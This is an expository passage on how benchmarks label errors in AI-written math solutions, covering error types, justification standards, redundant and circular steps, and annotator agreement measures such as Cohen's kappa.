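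As a result, nobody can use the labels to find out which kinds of error a critic model misses. He et al. could do this with DeltaBench. Among the five most common types, most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. The same critic could therefore score quite differently on two benchmarks with different mixes of errors.

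Another option is to allow several error types per solution. Yoshida and colleagues did this and assigned 634 labels to their 583 problems. This avoids a forced choice but makes the percentages harder to interpret. They report that arithmetic and algebraic errors make up 23.2% of all reasoning errors, but this is 135 labels divided by 583 problems. These errors make up 21.3% of the labels. Guo and colleagues instead record one primary type per flawed solution, and Petrov and colleagues record only the type of the first failure.

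### How much justification a step needs

Graders can check a calculation by repeating it, but whether they find a logical gap in a solution depends on how much justification they demand.

A grader who is checking the reasoning in a solution should not accept a general rule inferred only from examples, even if the rule is true. Suppose a solution calculates that 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 equal 1, 4, 9 and 16, and concludes from these four sums that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². This is true, but the same kind of reasoning can lead to a false conclusion, even with ten times as many examples. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a solution might conclude that it always does, but n = 40 gives 1,681 = 41².

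However, no solution can justify everything. Step 13 of the greatest common factor attempt states without proof that the greatest common factor is the product of the lowest powers of the common primes. Few graders would object, since anyone who can follow the rest of the solution knows this rule.

The datasets' standards fall between these extremes. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. *Hard2Verify* is stricter and gives no credit to a step claiming that X follows from Y unless the solution has justified Y sufficiently and used it properly. The 30-second rule for PRM800K is a different kind of test, because a correct step can fail it even if its logic has no gap.

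In *Hard2Verify*, the strict standard caught an error in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to a problem from the 2023 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. The annotators objected that "the equality holds only at one point", so the coefficients need not match. For example, x² and 2x are equal at x = 2 but have different coefficients. Agreement at d + 1 different points would prove two polynomials of degree at most d identical, but a single point is enough only if both are constants.

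The claim about the coefficients could still be true, so this error is a logical gap and not necessarily a false statement. A grader who tested the claim on more inputs might find no counterexample and accept it. Under the strict standard, the step is wrong whether or not the claim is true, because the solution has not proved it.

The other solution, by Claude Sonnet 4, is to a problem from the 2024 shortlist. It states that if α is not an even integer, then α = m + β, with m odd and 2/3 ≤ β < 1. The annotators pointed out that this ignores the branch where m is even and β is between 0 and 1/3, which includes 2.2 = 2 + 0.2. This is a missing case, but the statement as quoted is also false, because 2.2 is not an even integer and cannot be written in the form described. The line would have been a legitimate start to a proof if it had said "suppose that" and the solution had dealt with the other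 values later.

This solution uses Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the multiples of an irrational number spread out between the whole numbers. The annotators also objected that it does not specify which estimate it takes from the theorem or how it chooses n. This fault is milder than the missing branch because the theorem is real and a specialist might be able to supply the details, but other readers could not check the step as written.

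A useful test for a gap is whether filling it takes an idea that the solution doesn't contain. Proving that two polynomials agree everywhere takes such an idea, as does handling a new branch. Leaving out a routine calculation is a matter of style, because completing it takes no new idea. The details of Weyl's theorem fall somewhere between, and competent graders could reasonably differ on them.

Critic models tend to be more lenient than the annotators. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted both the polynomial step and the incomplete case analysis, and *Hard2Verify* reports that the model repeatedly accepted partial or poorly justified claims. Petrov and colleagues found a similar problem in proof writing, where o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial".

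A strict standard is fairest when the prompt includes it. Petrov and colleagues told the models to include every step and warned that merely stating a result would not be enough. *Hard2Verify* asked for a step-by-step proof like one an olympiad contestant would write. If the prompt asks only for a final answer with some working, an unproved pattern may be an adequate response, though it is still not a proof.

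A strict standard can greatly reduce the number of solutions judged correct. Guo and colleagues treat reasoning as correct only if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, with no gaps or unjustified conclusions. Their two models reached the right answer to 13 of 31 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but none of the 13 solutions met this standard. On easier problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, 28 of 52 right-answer solutions met it. Many of the others may have failed because of gaps, since solutions by guesswork made up 34.1% of all the flawed solutions in the dataset. A grader looking only for false statements might have accepted some of the solutions with gaps.

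### Fixed lists, observed errors and planted errors

Guo and colleagues fixed their five error types before annotation. A fixed list gives all annotators the same choices and makes it possible to compare datasets, but it may not fit the mistakes they find. "Logical fallacies", the type for faulty reasoning that the other types don't cover, accounted for 59.8% of the flawed solutions. Calculation errors, circular reasoning and inequality errors together accounted for only about 6%. The "logical fallacies" type doesn't distinguish a missing case from an invalid deduction or a misused theorem.

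Even a rough list of error types can help a critic model. When Guo and colleagues added theirs to the prompt, four models' F1 scores for identifying flawed solutions rose by 4 to 14 points. Some of this gain may have come from telling the critic what the annotators were looking for. Without being told that guessing counts as an error, a critic might reasonably accept a solution with a guessed but correct answer.

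Error types drawn from observed mistakes fit the data more closely. Yoshida and colleagues took their broad categories from earlier studies and dropped those tied to one field, such as geometric errors. They then read the failed solutions and grouped similar mistakes. This revealed faults that a designer might not think of, such as the 37 cases in which the model derived the right result but gave a different final answer.

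An observed list is also limited by its sample. The second most common class, with 69 problems, is misreading figures, tables and graphs. Llama 3.3 70B accepts only text, so it had to interpret diagrams from written descriptions or code, and a model that accepts images might make fewer of these mistakes. The sample also contains only solutions marked wrong for their final answer, so it leaves out solutions with gaps that didn't affect the answer. This may be why none of the 21 classes is for a true but unjustified claim. One class, with 15 problems, covers cases where the model was right or the dataset's answer was wrong, rather than model errors.

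Yoshida and colleagues tested whether their finer classes were useful by turning eight of them into five questions for a model to consider as it worked. One question, whether the solution has used every condition in the text, led a model to the correct answer in the egg problem. They compared this prompt with one that mentioned only two broad categories on 4,300 MATH problems. The average number of wrong answers fell from 1,102 to 1,079 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 474 to 443 for Qwen3-32B and from 2,067 to 2,022 for Gemma 2 27B. Accuracy therefore rose by about half a percentage point to one point. The detailed prompt also contained more questions, and the researchers had tuned its wording on other MATH problems, so the finer classes may not account for all of the improvement.

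A third approach is to have a model plant errors in correct solutions. MathCheck-GSM, which Zheng and colleagues compare with *ProcessBench*, has 516 synthetic test cases based on GSM8K. PRMBench uses a language model to insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. With planted errors, researchers can easily collect many examples of a rare type, and they know from the start where each error is. They can also put different errors into the same solution, which is almost impossible with natural errors.

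The type of a planted error is less certain than its location, because the label is based on the instruction given to the model and the mistake may fit other types equally well. For example, a model asked to plant a conceptual error might write cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which a reader could take for a misremembered formula. Researchers also can't use planted errors to measure how often each type occurs naturally, because they decide how many of each to insert.

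*Hard2Verify* uses only natural errors because inserted ones may not resemble the mistakes models make. Mukherjee and colleagues' results support this concern, since GPT-4o did much better on inserted errors than on natural ones. An inserted error can stand out even more if later steps keep the original values, though in their dataset they did not.

Planted errors are not always easy to find, however. Recent frontier models often gave full marks to solutions that Sun and colleagues had spoiled by deleting or reordering steps. The two studies used different models and measures, but they suggest that how easily a planted error is found depends heavily on its type, and that a test made up of altered numbers would be a poor measure of whether a critic can detect missing justification.

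## Redundant, circular and irrelevant steps

DeltaBench lists redundancy as an error type, but a redundant step is a correct step that a reader could delete without harming the solution. Datasets often group such steps with circular reasoning, which is a more serious fault.

### Four kinds of step

One problem gives x² − x − 1 = 0 and asks for the value of x³ − 2x + 1. The equation gives x² = x + 1, so x³ = x² + x = 2x + 1, and the answer is (2x + 1) − 2x + 1 = 2. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reproduces several solutions to this problem. All the examples below come from that paper except the third, which is invented.

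- A solution restates what it knows if it derives x² = x + 1 and derives it again three steps later.
- A true step goes unused if the solution finds x = (1 ± √5)/2 with the quadratic formula and never needs the value.
- A step is off topic if it remarks that the ratios of successive Fibonacci numbers approach (1 + √5)/2.
- An argument is circular if it assumes that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2, rearranges the equation and concludes that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2.

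Finding x is a sensible first move, even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The remark about Fibonacci numbers could not have helped.

Only the circular argument fails to prove its result. A conclusion that follows from earlier results still follows when the solution adds another true statement, even a pointless one. A reader can ignore the repetition, the quadratic formula and the Fibonacci numbers and still have a proof. If the reader removes the assumption from the circular argument, nothing supports its conclusion.

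"The value is 2, therefore the value is 2" is a valid inference, because the conclusion can't be false if the premise is true. The fault is that the solution presents the value as established when it rests on an unjustified assumption. A grader who requires every claim to follow from the problem or from justified steps should reject the argument.

It is less obvious which line to mark. The error is in the line that claims to verify the assumption, though *PRMBench* also marks the lines that introduce it. Assuming a value in order to test it is legitimate. Here, assuming 3 and simplifying the left-hand side properly would have given 2 = 3, which rules out the guess. The written solution skips this simplification and repeats the assumption as if it were verified.

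### Whether to penalise the other three

Redundant steps use extra computation and take time to read. They can also hide a gap in the reasoning. Another solution in *PRMBench* correctly reduces a product of four terms such as 1 + cos(π/8) to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). It then takes six steps to calculate the sum of the two sines, gets the sum wrong, states that the sum doesn't help, and gives the product as 1/8 without deriving it.

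That answer is right, but no step derives it. The missing argument is short. Since sin(3π/8) equals cos(π/8), the product is (½ sin(π/4))² = 1/8. A hurried reader could mistake the detour for a derivation because it appears where the derivation should be.

The benchmark marks the whole detour as wrong, including the correct formula for a sum of sines and the true remark that the sum doesn't help. A grader looking for the gap would mark the line that states 1/8.

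However, rechecking and exploring can help a model reach the right answer. Most of the successful traces that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied contained some backtracking. Backtracking isn't the same as redundancy, but a rule against all reconsideration would penalise those traces.

Nobody can be sure that a step is useless until the solution is finished. For example, solving for x with the quadratic formula becomes unnecessary only when the solver notices that x² can be replaced with x + 1. A process reward model (PRM) that scores the formula step as soon as it appears does so before later steps show whether the solution needs it.

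Cost aside, penalising redundancy is easiest to justify in the final write-up, which exists to be read, and hardest to justify in the trace. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in *DAG-Math*, accepting dead ends and self-correction while a model is thinking but expecting its output to contain only the finished argument.

### ReasonEval's two scores

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, score errors and redundancy separately. Their evaluator, ReasonEval, is a language model whose output layer they replaced with one that gives three probabilities for each step: positive, neutral and negative. They trained several versions on PRM800K, whose neutral label covers correct steps that make no progress. The two scores for a step are

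validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral).

If the evaluator assigns a restatement of the question probabilities of 0.10 for positive and 0.88 for neutral, the step's validity is their sum, 0.98, and its redundancy is the neutral probability, 0.88. The evaluator therefore classifies the step as correct but useless.

Xia and colleagues describe redundancy as a step's lack of usefulness given that the step is valid, but their formula doesn't quite measure that. If a step has a 0.05 probability of being valid and useful, 0.15 of being valid but redundant, and 0.80 of being invalid, its redundancy score is only 0.15 because it is probably invalid. The probability that it is redundant given that it is valid is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

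ReasonEval scores a whole solution by the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any step. The lowest validity is a natural choice because one invalid step makes a solution unsound. The highest redundancy is harder to defend, because a solution with one restatement can score the same as one that is mostly padding. Averaging the redundancy scores identified redundant solutions slightly better in tests, but Xia and colleagues kept the maximum, partly because they expect future evaluators to be less noisy.

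Xia and colleagues tested the evaluator on two sets of solutions. For validity, undergraduates labelled 159 solutions with right final answers, and 83 of these solutions contained a wrong step. For redundancy, the researchers took 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, half of them with redundant steps. They measured performance by AUC, the percentage chance that the evaluator ranks a random faulty step as worse than a random good one, so guessing gives 50.

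The 34-billion-parameter version had the highest score on wrong steps, 92.8, but scored 67.3 on redundant steps, below all the 7-billion-parameter versions. No version scored above 72.2 on redundant steps, although that test should have been easier because its solutions came from the same source as the training data. The PRM from Math-Shepherd, trained on only two labels, scored 53.0 on redundant steps. Xia and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the ambiguity of redundancy.

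The training labels add to that ambiguity. Even the plan in step 1 of the greatest common factor attempt is labeled neutral, and an evaluator trained on such labels learns to classify plans as redundant.

Xia and colleagues then scored 100 solutions to each MATH problem from two families of models, Abel and WizardMath. Three of their findings bear on redundancy or its relation to correctness:

- Abel's solutions were usually more redundant, because they often begin by restating the problem.
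- Solutions with wrong answers were more redundant than those with right ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of the method makes more attempts that lead nowhere.
- More right answers didn't always mean better reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter WizardMath model answered 31.0% of problems correctly and a 70-billion-parameter one 18.7%, but about one in six of the right-answer solutions from each contained a wrong step.

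The first two findings rely on the 34-billion-parameter version, which detects redundancy poorly. The result about Abel is still plausible because the restatements are easy to see, but the explanation for wrong answers is less certain.

A training experiment gives some evidence that removing redundancy saves computation. Xia and colleagues started with 10,000 solutions by GPT-3.5-turbo and removed those with a redundancy score above 0.15, which left 71.9%. A model trained on the remainder answered 21.8% of MATH problems correctly, compared with 22.2% for a model trained on the full set and 20.3% for models trained on random subsets of the same size. Its solutions were about 6% shorter than those of the full-set model. Some of the advantage over random subsets may come from removing wrong solutions, since these tend to get high redundancy scores.

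### Planted redundancy and circularity in *PRMBench*

*PRMBench* tests whether PRMs and critic models can detect particular faults. Song and colleagues took fully correct PRM800K solutions and had GPT-4o insert a specified fault into each one. For redundancy, they told it to change a correct chain A → B into A → C → B, where C is one or more removable steps. For circularity, they told it to make the reasoning leave a step and then return to it, as in A → C → A → B.

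Each category has 758 solutions. The redundant solutions average 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 are planted faults, and the circular ones average 10.3 steps, of which 2.8 are planted faults. Volunteers checked a tenth of the whole benchmark and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable.

A loop of this kind isn't necessarily circular in the logical sense. A solution that returns to A and continues to B has unnecessary steps, but A may still be properly justified. Song and colleagues' example for the category, the one that assumes the value 2, has a different fault. *R-PRM* (2025), which tests a PRM on the benchmark, describes the category as conclusions reintroduced as premises, which fits the example better than the definition. A score for this category therefore can't show whether a model missed a harmless repetition or an unsupported proof.

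The redundancy labels have a similar problem. One solution converts 1,000,000 lire to dollars by first computing 1.50/1,200 = 0.00125. GPT-4o inserted steps that repeat the division and the multiplication, and the benchmark counts both as faults. In another category, a solution finds that a pencil costs 29 cents and then checks the price against both equations in the problem. The benchmark counts these checks as correct steps, although a reader could delete them too. Substituting into the original equations is a better check than repeating a division, but the definition of redundancy does not distinguish between them.

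Some redundant steps also remain in the supposedly clean part of the solutions. In the example that showed GPT-4o how to insert redundant steps, the original solution already calculates x with the quadratic formula and never uses the result. The benchmark marks only the inserted step, so a PRM that rejected the unused calculation would lose credit.

The next table shows the share of planted steps that each model caught and the share of the remaining steps that it accepted.

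| Model | Redundant steps caught | Other steps accepted | Circular steps caught | Other steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 3.5% | 98.0% | 16.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 97.4% | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 43.7% | 55.6% | 58.6% | 49.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 94.0% | 13.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 66.5% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 47.1% | 90.9% | 44.0% | 82.8% |

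The smaller Qwen PRM missed almost all the redundant steps but caught 60.5% of the false claims that GPT-4o had planted in a confident tone. This is expected of a PRM trained to judge correctness, since a step repeating a true statement is still correct. Its low score on redundant steps therefore doesn't mean that it works badly. Its score of 16.3% on circular steps is more worrying, at least for those that assume their conclusion.

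The Math-Shepherd PRM caught more redundant steps only because it rejected many steps of every kind. It rejected 43.7% of the planted steps and 44.4% of the others, so it did not distinguish between the two. GPT-4o also rejected a third of the good steps.

Song and colleagues combine both kinds of accuracy into a score out of 100, on which random guessing gets 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored highest in both categories, with 68.5 for redundancy and 63.8 for circularity. Human volunteers scored 80.2 and 81.7 on samples of 50 solutions. They fell short of 100, which suggests that the labels are open to dispute, though the volunteers may also have made mistakes.

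Song and colleagues propose improving PRMs by training them on fewer neutral steps. They didn't test this, and a PRM that sees fewer examples of redundancy might just become less certain about it. A separate output for neutral steps, as in ReasonEval, is a more direct solution. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) still uses the benchmark, and reports results on it for redundancy and circularity separately from those for false or contradictory steps, which is the right way to read them.

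### The 27% figure in DeltaBench

The evidence so far concerns short solutions. He and colleagues had people tag each section of the long traces in DeltaBench as useful or not. On average, 73% of a trace's sections were useful, and He and colleagues call the other 27% redundant. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest useful share and QwQ-32B-Preview the lowest, at 70%.

A section counts as useful if it can help lead to the right answer, even if it is incorrect or the model never used it. False sections will often fail this criterion because they lead away from the answer, so the 27% may include many wrong sections as well as true but unnecessary ones. The problem is worse because He et al. chose traces that were likely to contain errors.

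The words "can help" also leave a lot to the annotator's judgment. Suppose a section starts with an attempt to factor x² + 3x − 12, shows that no whole numbers work and switches to the quadratic formula. One annotator could call the attempt useful because it rules out a method, and another useless because the answer doesn't depend on it. When a trace ends with a wrong answer, the annotator has to imagine a successful continuation and decide whether the section would have contributed to it.

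Other features of the measurement could lower the figure. A section can contain dozens of steps, and one useful result may be enough for the whole section to count as useful, even if many of its other steps are repetitive.

The figure is also an average of each trace's share of useless sections, so a long, repetitive trace counts no more than a short one. This average can differ from the share of useless sections across all traces combined. If one trace has 1 useless section out of 4 and another has 20 out of 40, the average is 37.5%, but 48% of all the sections are useless.

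DeltaBench records correctness separately from usefulness, so redundancy can be counted better from the sections tagged correct but not useful, which most closely match the definition used here. The 27% is better described as the average share of a trace that annotators thought would not help.

### A deletion test

A dependency graph gives a more exact test, because it shows which later steps use each result. Zhang and colleagues call a solution logically closed if every step except the final answer feeds at least one later step. A grader can turn this into a test for redundancy:

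1. Draw an arrow to each step from the earlier steps it needs.
2. Start at the final answer and follow the arrows backwards, marking every step on the way.
3. Delete the unmarked steps.
4. Check that each remaining step still follows from the problem and the steps before it.

In the solution that GPT-4o learned from, the answer depends on the substitution x² = x + 1 and the algebra after it. The test deletes the planted step, which derives the substitution again, and the four opening steps, which solve for x. By this test, five of the ten steps are redundant, whereas *PRMBench* marks only one.

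Zhang and colleagues use logical closure to compare models from the Gemini, GPT and Qwen3 families. They report that exploring several branches can raise the share of correct answers, but the share of solutions that are both correct and free of unused steps stays similar across models. A model that gets more answers right may therefore also write more steps that its final argument doesn't need.

The test can keep unnecessary steps, because the graph shows which steps a solution uses rather than which ones the shortest solution would need. In the greatest common factor attempt, steps 9 to 11 find the powers of 3, 7 and the larger primes in 20!. The test marks these steps because step 12 uses them to write the full factorisation, which the answer then uses. But 200,000 has no prime factors except 2 and 5, so the solution could have ignored the other primes.

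Repetition can also make the graph ambiguous. If a solution derives x² = x + 1 twice and then uses it, the arrow could start from either copy. A grader who draws it from the second copy will keep a step that the solution doesn't need.

The test also does not detect false statements or circular arguments. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a solution wrongly claims that an equation always has two solutions, then ignores the claim and reaches the right answer. The test would delete the claim as unused, but a grader counting errors should still record it. Their framework assumes there are no circular dependencies. In a written solution, where arrows run only from earlier steps to later ones, a circular argument looks like an ordinary chain that begins with an unsupported assumption. Every step in the chain feeds the next, so the test deletes none of them, and only its fourth stage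 can expose the problem.

The hardest case is a check that finds nothing wrong. Suppose the model had factored 200,000 correctly, reached 40,000 and confirmed that 40,000 divides 200,000. No later step would use this check, so the test would delete it. In the actual attempt, the same check would have shown that 320,000 is too large to divide 200,000. The correction would have depended on the check, so the test would have kept the check.

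The model would have had the same reason to make the check both times, but the test's result depends on what the check found. Graders can avoid this by labeling checks separately and asking whether each one could have revealed a mistake. Dividing 200,000 by the proposed factor could have revealed one, but writing "yes, that is correct" could not.

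## How far annotators agree on where and why a solution goes wrong

Graders can disagree about whether a step is redundant or wrong. A label is more trustworthy if another competent grader would have chosen it too. To check this, a project can have several people grade the same solutions independently and compare their labels.

### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high even if they seldom agree on which solutions are flawed. When Uesato and colleagues' two annotators checked right-answer solutions by the model trained on human-written ones, both found a mistake in 4.8% of the solutions, and at least one did in 18.0%. If the two found mistakes equally often, 1,000 solutions would divide as follows:

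| | Second annotator finds a mistake | Second annotator finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator finds a mistake | 48 | 66 | 114 |
| First annotator finds none | 66 | 820 | 886 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The annotators agree on 868 solutions, or 86.8%. But when one found a mistake, the other also found one in only 48 of 114 cases (42%). Most of the agreement is on solutions that neither marked, and two people who each marked 11.4% of solutions at random would also both leave most solutions unmarked.

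Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ = 0.114² + 0.886² = 0.798, so κ = (0.868 − 0.798) / (1 − 0.798) = 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For the model trained on its own right-answer attempts, the same calculation gives a raw agreement of 76.2% and a kappa of 0.25.

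Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random. In the table above, α is 1 − 0.132/0.202, which is also 0.35. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it allows any number of annotators, even if the number varies from one solution to the next. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others, so that choosing step 2 instead of step 3 counts for less than choosing step 2 instead of step 9. For a first-error index, −1 would need separate treatment, because "no error" is not close to "error in step 0" in any useful sense.

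Both statistics depend on how common errors are. Two equally careful pairs of annotators can get different kappas if one pair grades mostly sound solutions and the other grades an even mix of sound and flawed ones. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate.

### Whether, where and why

Two annotators can agree that a solution is flawed but disagree about which step is wrong, or agree on the step but explain the mistake differently. In the greatest common factor attempt, both might return an index of 2, but one might call the false factorisation a slip and the other a misremembered fact.

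Raw agreement can only fall as the question becomes more specific, but chance agreement falls too. Suppose half the solutions in a dataset are flawed, each has nine steps, and first errors are spread evenly over the steps. Two people guessing at those rates would agree 50% of the time on whether a solution is flawed, but only 28% of the time on which step, if any, has the first error. A raw agreement of 70% therefore gives a kappa of 0.40 for the first question and 0.58 for the second.

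Zeng and colleagues measured all three kinds of agreement for MR-GSM8K, but between models and human labels rather than between people. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the models they tested in 2024, rejected 91.8% of the flawed solutions. It named the same first wrong step as the annotators in 48.8% of them, and both the same step and an acceptable reason in 46.3%, so when it found the step it was almost always right about the reason. Phi-3 Mini, a much smaller model, rejected 98.5% of the flawed solutions, but only because it rejected nearly every solution. It matched the step in 32.9% of the flawed solutions and the reason in 18.0%.

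Accepting a reason for an error is also easier than agreeing on its type. A reader can accept "the model dropped a minus sign" without deciding whether that was a calculation error or a misremembered formula. *ProcessBench* has no figure for agreement on error types because its annotators didn't record them.

### How *ProcessBench* settled its labels

Zheng and colleagues required their annotators to complete a tutorial and pass an exam. Three annotators graded each solution independently. If they didn't all give the same first-error index, a fourth graded it, and then a fifth if necessary, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions in all.

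The next table shows how many annotators it took to get three matching labels for the solutions they kept.

| Problem set | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: four needed | Flawed: five needed | Flawless: first three agreed | Flawless: four needed | Flawless: five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
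| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because annotators who reject a solution can still choose different steps, while those who accept it all give the same label, −1. The table doesn't show how many disagreements were about whether there was an error and how many were only about where it was.

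These percentages also overstate agreement because they leave out the solutions annotators disagreed on most. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions. But 30% of the solutions they graded were discarded for lack of agreement, and the first three can't have agreed on any of those, so they agreed on about 46% of all the solutions they graded.

The discards also suggest that the disagreements weren't just random slips. If every annotator had the same chance of choosing the right index on every flawed Omni-MATH solution, and wrong choices never matched, a chance of about 76% would reproduce the 47.8% in the table. But then only about 10% of these solutions would be discarded, and even fewer in the other groups. A discard rate of 30% makes more sense if the experts disagreed much more on some solutions than on others.

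The rule can discard a solution even when annotators mostly agree that it is flawed. If two choose step 3, two choose step 4 and one answers −1, four of the five have found an error, but no label has three votes.

In fewer than 1% of cases, three annotators agreed that every step was correct although the final answer didn't match the reference answer. Either the annotators had missed a mistake or the reference answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues also discarded these solutions, most of which were for Olympiad-level problems.

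### Screening and review in other datasets

For the second phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues screened labellers with 30 questions that the researchers had already labelled. To pass, labellers had to agree with these "gold" labels at least 75% of the time. The test could exclude people who had misunderstood the task, but it still allowed disagreement on up to a quarter of the labels. Screening also selects people who share the researchers' judgement on borderline steps, so later agreement among them may be higher than among equally skilled but unscreened mathematicians.

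MR-GSM8K kept the solutions that annotators disagreed about. Zeng and colleagues had two people label each solution, and a supervisor decided when the two differed on whether it was correct or where it first went wrong. The annotation team then rechecked a random half of the labels, and the researchers inspected about 10% themselves.

For DeltaBench, He and colleagues assigned three annotators and two reviewers to each trace, and five more people made spot checks. Some annotators were contractors the researchers had hired directly, and the rest came from two outside suppliers. Each of the three groups received a different part of the data, with some deliberate overlap so that the researchers could calculate a consistency rate. If the rate was too low, the annotators had to revise their work. This is a sensible way to improve labels, but a rate calculated after revision doesn't measure how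 often people agree independently.

The same problem applies to *Hard2Verify*. Its researchers graded three solutions themselves, discussed them with the annotators and adjusted the instructions before the main work began. In the three rounds of review, reviewers checked existing labels and may have accepted doubtful ones they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The paper reports more than 500 hours of work but no agreement statistic, so it's unclear how many labels changed during review.

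### How well model judges match people

Raw agreement is as misleading for model judges as for people. In *Hard2Verify*, annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong, so a judge that approved every step would agree with them 58% of the time. The kappas below are calculated from published accuracies. The 2025 models used the *Hard2Verify* prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the panel used the prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote for *Reasoning Jury*.

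| Judge | Raw agreement with annotators | Wrong steps caught | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every step | 58% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 14% | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 44% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 63% | 0.54 |
| Panel of five models, including GPT-5.4 | 84% | 87% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 79% | 0.74 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators on almost two thirds of the steps, but a judge that approved every step would have done almost as well. GPT-5 agreed with them much better, and the results from 2026 don't improve on it. Given the same prompt, GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-5. Wang and colleagues' panel scored 84.4 ± 2.5 and GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9 ± 2.8, a difference within sampling error.

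The labels may limit these scores. If expert annotators working independently would reach a kappa of about 0.75 with one another, GPT-5 is as consistent with them as another expert would be, but if they would reach 0.95, it is much less consistent. *Hard2Verify* publishes no figure that would show which is the case. Its annotators were also allowed to use language models, which may have moved some labels towards the models' own judgements.

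A model's findings also differ from run to run. Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b three times on the same solutions and had the three copies debate their findings. The final verdict scored 82.3, 13 points above the best single run. Most of the gain came from errors that one run had found and another had missed.

Yang and colleagues instead asked people to review the judges' labels. The reviewers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's. Seeing the verdicts first may have raised these rates. Reviewers also had to reject a correct verdict if its explanation was unreasonable, which could have lowered the rates, so GPT-4o's verdicts alone may have been right more than 66.8% of the time. The approval rates can't be compared directly with the kappas above.

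### Why annotators disagree

Difficulty is the best-supported cause of disagreement. In *ProcessBench*, agreement falls with each harder problem set, for both flawed and flawless solutions. Annotators agreed less often on the flawless Omni-MATH solutions than on the flawless OlympiadBench ones, even though the Omni-MATH solutions are shorter (7.4 steps on average, compared with 8.7). Length alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, though it may explain part of it, because longer solutions have more steps to disagree about.

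The *ProcessBench* annotators hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions and answers but still told them to check every step. Having the references probably made the annotators more accurate on hard problems. It can also make annotators agree for a bad reason, if they all distrust a valid method because the reference uses a different one. *Hard2Verify* tries to prevent this by telling annotators that the reference is only one possible approach. All the *ProcessBench* annotators had the references, so we can't tell from its figures how large either effect was.

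Vague rules cause a different kind of disagreement. Two experts may understand a proof equally well and still differ over whether a missing justification makes a step wrong. More training in mathematics won't settle this, and neither will adding annotators, who would have to guess at the same rule. *ProcessBench* allows this kind of disagreement because its four error categories are only examples. The instructions for *Hard2Verify* are more specific. For example, if a proof claims that a second case follows "by a similar argument", annotators have to confirm that the argument applies to that case.

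Step boundaries matter most for agreement on where an error is. If one annotator blames the line that sets up a false equation and another blames the next line, which uses it, merging the two lines into one step would make them agree. Higher agreement can therefore come from longer steps rather than clearer judgements. For this reason alone, DeltaBench's sections, which can contain dozens of steps, should be easier to agree on than single lines, although annotators also had to record the first wrong step within each section.

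### Adjudicating or keeping every label

In adjudication, someone settles a disagreement between annotators and the dataset keeps only the result. This works well when one annotator has made a slip. Someone who missed that 2⁵·10⁴ is 320,000 would presumably accept the correction, and the mistaken label isn't worth keeping. Adjudication also keeps difficult solutions that *ProcessBench* would discard, and discarding them can change a dataset's reported error rate.

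Having a supervisor settle disagreements works less well when annotators disagree because the rule is unclear. Suppose the supervisor chooses step 3 in the earlier split, where two annotators voted for step 3, two for step 4 and one for −1. A critic model that answers 4 then gets no credit, although two experts gave the same answer. The published label also doesn't show that the annotators disagreed.

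The alternative is to publish every annotator's label. In this example, readers would see that 80% of annotators found an error but were evenly divided between two steps. A benchmark could give partial credit for either step, and a PRM could learn from a probability instead of a yes or no. Anyone could also apply a stricter or more lenient rule later, as Uesato and colleagues did with their two annotators.

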